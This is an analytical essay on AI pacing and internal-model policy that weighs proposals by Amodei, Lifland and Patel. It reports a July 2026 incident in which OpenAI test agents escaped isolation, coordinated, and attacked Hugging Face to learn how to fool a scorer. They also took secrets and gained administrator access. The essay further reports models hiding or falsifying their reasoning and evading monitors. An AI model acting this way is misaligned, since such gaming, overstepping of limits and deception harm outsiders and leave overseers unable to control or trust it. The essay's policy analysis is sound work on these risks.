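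Axios reported that OpenAI's approach to its cyber models resembles Anthropic's, and that OpenAI gives unrestricted versions only to vetted researchers, government bodies and corporate partners. This fits Amodei's account, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to avoid arming criminals, so it may not have been following Anthropic's example. The mechanism Amodei describes is likely to be weaker across borders. An engineer choosing between two companies in San Francisco can influence both, but probably has little effect on a company in Beijing.

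Amodei acknowledges a tension in his "race to the top" strategy. A leading company has more power to get others to adopt safer practices, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Competition can also weaken safety practices. In February 2026, his own company, Anthropic, loosened its safety promises partly because competitors might not match them. The strategy seems most useful for practices that require little sacrifice or help a company recruit. Delaying a release for months requires a large sacrifice, and a rival gains by not doing the same.

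### Whether a national lead is long enough

In September, Amodei hoped to give safety researchers an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks they need much longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He says the US lead over China is much shorter than that, so success probably requires international coordination.

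The group's model of AI progress also suggests that some voluntary pauses would delay dangerous abilities very little. If a company postpones a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks but continues its research, the model predicts that those abilities will arrive a median of two or three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Presumably the effect is small because the company's staff and existing AI systems keep making discoveries that they can use when training starts. Lifland expects a longer delay from a proposed waiting period before companies use new models for AI research, though still far less than he wants.

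Lifland's estimate of many years is a judgement about an unsolved problem that nobody can check yet. But his conclusion about China doesn't require the estimate to be that high. If the American lead is about four to seven months, the gap by which open models trail in cyber tests, American companies would lose it by taking even Amodei's year or two alone. That gap is only a rough guide to the lead, because Chinese companies may have better unpublished models, and a lead in hacking may differ from a lead in AI research. American policy could also lengthen the lead, for example by restricting chip exports or limiting distillation.

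Amodei wants coordination with China as well as export controls, and Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly says a domestic slowdown would be enough. They disagree most about what to do first. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because, in his view, democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind, while trying to slow China down.

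His plan uses up the American lead while the talks continue. If the lead is several months, negotiators would have less time to reach at least an outline agreement, and some way to verify it, than Ofcom has already spent investigating Grok. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help them build trust but wouldn't limit how fast either country may develop AI.

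## Models withheld from the public but used inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, so withholding it for safety may not slow the company's own research. This hardly mattered with GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text but was little help in building GPT-3. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, and critics were asking whether a model too dangerous to release was safe for its maker to use.

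### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

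The sources said that more capable models are better at cheating on the tests that reinforcement learning rewards them for passing, and that the most advanced ones also hide or falsify some of their written reasoning, as Pachocki had warned.

According to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Another idea was to keep the strongest models internal and sell products built with them, for example in science and mathematics.

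OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. But Anthropic's reply concedes the main point. The employees complained that the models are hard to control, which is a problem wherever they run, whereas keeping the models inside the company would remove most of the danger of misuse by criminals.

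### The attack on Hugging Face

An unreleased model can harm outsiders, as happened with OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of the damage came from a research model it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, played a smaller part.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be unsolvable. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some found a way to leave messages for one another and get online. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, later studied what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents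 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the answers. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check.

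Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One had decided not to harm real systems but continued when another agent sent it the word "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a customer of Modal Labs and broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. In a separate test, a different internal model found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to give itself administrator privileges.

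OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

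One OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test.

The internal models also ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers, because the company wanted to measure their full capabilities. Its monitors that read models' reasoning were not running during these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that running a model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same tasks.

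Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR's group spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Its remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI, and it did not confirm OpenAI's own report. The group took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what the group published. The investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

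Other companies have had trouble with internal agents too. The Decoder reports that in May 2026, before the attack, METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei called for slower gains in capability. His essay of 30 November proposes a specific limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks no company should let a model build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and then let that successor build the next. He thinks this may soon be possible, and points out that AI companies have already used AI in smaller ways for years, such as writing code to filter data.

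Amodei suggests that a company that trains a significantly more capable model should have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. As Lifland quotes the proposal, the wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before using it internally, and he wants the government to be able to block internal use as well as public release.

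Anthropic will try a shorter version itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in such research. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work.

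A waiting period delays research by less than its own length, because the staff can keep working with the older model. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to develop with the old model's help, or 120 days with the new model, which makes the work go 1.5 times as fast. With a 60-day wait, the staff would do a third of the work with the old model and the rest in another 80 days with the new one. They would finish in 140 days, 20 days later than without the wait. The delay is longer when the new model speeds up the work more. If it tripled their speed, the same wait would delay them by 40 days.

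Lifland's group has a much more detailed model of AI progress. It predicts that applying a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement in a company's models, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. Lifland stresses that all these figures are highly uncertain. He likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

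The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks it would have been fairer to say 85 instead of 50. He optimistically assumes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Even if Anthropic's staff did nothing during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

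Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei's plan assumes very competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptable. He thinks this is partly true, because safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, and careless developers can make the risks much worse. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the superintelligence it is racing to build.

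The Hugging Face incident supports both parts of that judgement. Better operations would probably have prevented it, because OpenAI already had suitable monitors but had not applied them to the test. However, such monitors work only when a model's written reasoning is honest, and the people who spoke to Axios said it sometimes isn't.

The incident also shows a limit of any waiting period. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and a company would presumably keep testing a new model during the wait, since testing is much of the reason to wait. A waiting period would therefore not have stopped the attack, though proper isolation and monitoring of the tests might have.

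### Patel's amendment

Two days later, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who often interviews AI researchers, endorsed the waiting period but proposed in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Amodei's version gives people time to study a model, and Patel also wants them to learn by using it.

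He thinks that before releasing a model, companies should make it honest and helpful, and build the filters and monitors that stop users from getting help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work while American companies waited. He does not ask companies to release every model.

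His example is Anthropic's Mythos. Under his rule, Anthropic could not use Mythos for AI research unless Fable, the public model of the same class, had also been released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June, so 90 days of public use would have ended on 7 September, five months after the announcement. A 90-day wait that began when Anthropic finished training would have ended by 6 July.

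Patel's argument has three main parts:

1. Recursive self-improvement is the most dangerous use anyone will make of these models. If a company doesn't trust a model enough to let the public use it, it should trust it even less to build the next one.
2. The problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement. If its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be relied on to catch a group of agents corrupting the training data of future models.
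3. Left alone, companies will let the gap between their internal and public models grow, so somebody has to make them release.

Patel compares a company that keeps an untrustworthy model for its own research to someone who decides a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. The comparison fits OpenAI's case fairly well, since the agents got administrator access to a research cluster there and a later model used what they had left behind. Nobody has shown that they left it for that purpose, but the incident is a mild version of what Patel fears, which is that one generation of AI will make it easier for the next to escape.

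### Whether the gap will grow

Patel's forecast about the gap is based partly on arithmetic. A model three months ahead of the public one is about 19 per cent better if AI abilities double every year, but twice as good if they double every three months.

He also expects the lead, measured in months, to grow. To release a model, a company has to build filters, train the model for everyday tasks such as making slides, arrange secure hosting and deal with lawyers and the press. None of this helps its own research. Patel thinks AI may be a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish, and a company might then worry that each release would provoke the public or the government in a way that internal work would not.

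He argues that a company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of its current model. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's figures, which come from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

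These are one investor's estimates from a leaked document. They also show how much companies use their models internally, not how far those models are ahead of the public ones. For now, companies have strong reasons to keep releasing models. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its new shareholders expect it to sell its products. It also needs customers to help pay for its computing. Patel accepts that companies still serve users for such reasons, but he expects that they eventually won't need to. The discussions Mills reported suggest that some people inside the companies are already considering this possibility.

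### Whether the problems are really a subset

Some of the hardest problems of public release come from malicious users. These problems hardly arise inside a company, because most of its researchers don't want to do harm. This matters a great deal to the second part of Patel's argument.

| Problem | In public use | In the company's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack | Likely, given enough users | Unlikely, though an employee or a thief might |
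| Users become dependent on the model | Possible, as the lawsuits against OpenAI allege | A minor concern |
| The model breaks its limits to finish a task | Can harm users and outsiders | Can harm outsiders and the company's own systems |
| The model corrupts the training of its successor | Mostly impossible, since users can't reach the training systems | The main danger |

Only the third row is clearly a problem in both places, so the two sets overlap, but the first isn't a subset of the second. For example, a company could have a well-behaved model that criminals can still jailbreak into giving dangerous advice. The company would be right to keep that model from the public but could still reasonably use it in research.

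Patel would answer that the monitors are the same, so if they fail in public they can't be trusted inside. That is partly right, because a company may use the same kind of program to read a model's reasoning in both places. But a filter that blocks questions about viruses does a different job from a monitor that looks for sabotage in training code. If a user gets past the filter by disguising a question, the company learns little about whether its monitor would notice a model tampering with data, and the monitor could fail even if the filter works perfectly.

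So the strength of Patel's objection depends on why the company withheld the model. The objection is fairly weak for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back chiefly because attackers could have used it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. If a company kept using such a model to help build the next one, Patel's objection would apply in full. It also applies to the models that Mills's sources described, because the sources doubted that the companies could control those models.

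The first part of Patel's argument doesn't depend on the subset claim. AdamYedidia, who found the essay persuasive overall, restates that part as advice to take a lower-stakes risk before a higher-stakes one. But under Patel's rule the company takes both risks, so the rule reduces harm only if the public period prevents more harm than it adds.

Suppose 2 per cent of new models have a fault that would cause a disaster if the company used them in research, and releasing a model has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to an equally bad disaster through misuse. If 90 days of public use would expose half the faulty models, release prevents disasters from 1 per cent of models, five times as many as it causes. If public use would expose only one faulty model in twenty, release prevents disasters from 0.1 per cent of models and causes them from 0.2 per cent. To prevent at least as many disasters as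 it causes, release must expose at least one faulty model in ten, counting only faults that private testing during an ordinary waiting period would have missed.

### What ninety quiet days would reveal

AdamYedidia doubts that a period of public release without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for self-improvement. He doesn't say why in his post, but there are good reasons to agree.

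Patel would allow the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research and to run behind extra filters and monitors. The version inside the company would do that research and might have fewer safeguards. OpenAI found that a model can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software, so these differences can matter a lot. Ninety days without incident with one version could therefore be a poor guide to how the other behaves. A rule could narrow the gap by requiring companies to monitor a model at least as closely in their own research as in public use, even if they let their researchers ask it for things that customers can't.

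Companies also use models internally for different work. Most customers want help with things like emails, spreadsheets and ordinary programs, while a model that helps build its successor may run as thousands of agents for days, with access to training data and the company's computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved most when their tasks seemed impossible, they had an enormous allowance of computing, and they worked together. OpenAI gave some of them far more computing for reasoning than its customers can use. A customer would rarely create all those conditions by accident.

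Like any public release, the 90 days would also be better at catching careless models than models with hidden aims, which would gain more by waiting to misbehave until they were helping to train the next model. A model that breaks rules to please a user may well do the same to please a researcher, so a bad public record would be strong evidence against using it for self-improvement, though a good record would be much weaker evidence in favour.

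Patel has other reasons for his rule that don't depend on what a quiet period proves. He thinks it would alert the public and governments, prevent one company from gaining too much power, and weaken the race between companies. The first two seem plausible, because lawmakers could try the models that were about to build the next ones, and no company could work in secret with a model far beyond what anyone else had seen.

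The effect on the race is less clear. Rivals could use the 90 days to distil the model, which they can't do while it stays inside the company. Making the model refuse to do AI research wouldn't prevent this, because rivals could still train their own models on its answers about other subjects.

Patel's rule could also make companies hurry their safety tests. Under Amodei's 60-day rule, a company can start using its new model for research on day 60 whether it has spent 10 days or 50 on testing. Under Patel's rule, it must wait until 90 days after the model's public release, so research can start on day 100 if testing takes 10 days and on day 140 if it takes 50. A company in a close race could therefore start 40 days sooner by doing less of the testing that Patel wants. This would give companies another reason to move as fast as Anthropic did with Fable 5, which it released a week after saying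 it lacked the safeguards to release it.

The same pressure could do some good, because a company that can't use its best model for research until it has built decent public safeguards will probably put more money and people into building them. Whether it builds them well or just quickly depends on who decides whether they are good enough. Patel's rule would be much safer if an outside body, such as the government testers or licensed organisations that Amodei proposes, had to approve each release.

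Embedded evaluators could also watch the model working inside the company, where Patel thinks the danger is greatest, and might have pressed OpenAI to act on the warnings of May and June. But there would be few of them, and the company might limit what they could publish. Millions of customers would face no such limit, but they would be using a more closely guarded version of the model for different work.
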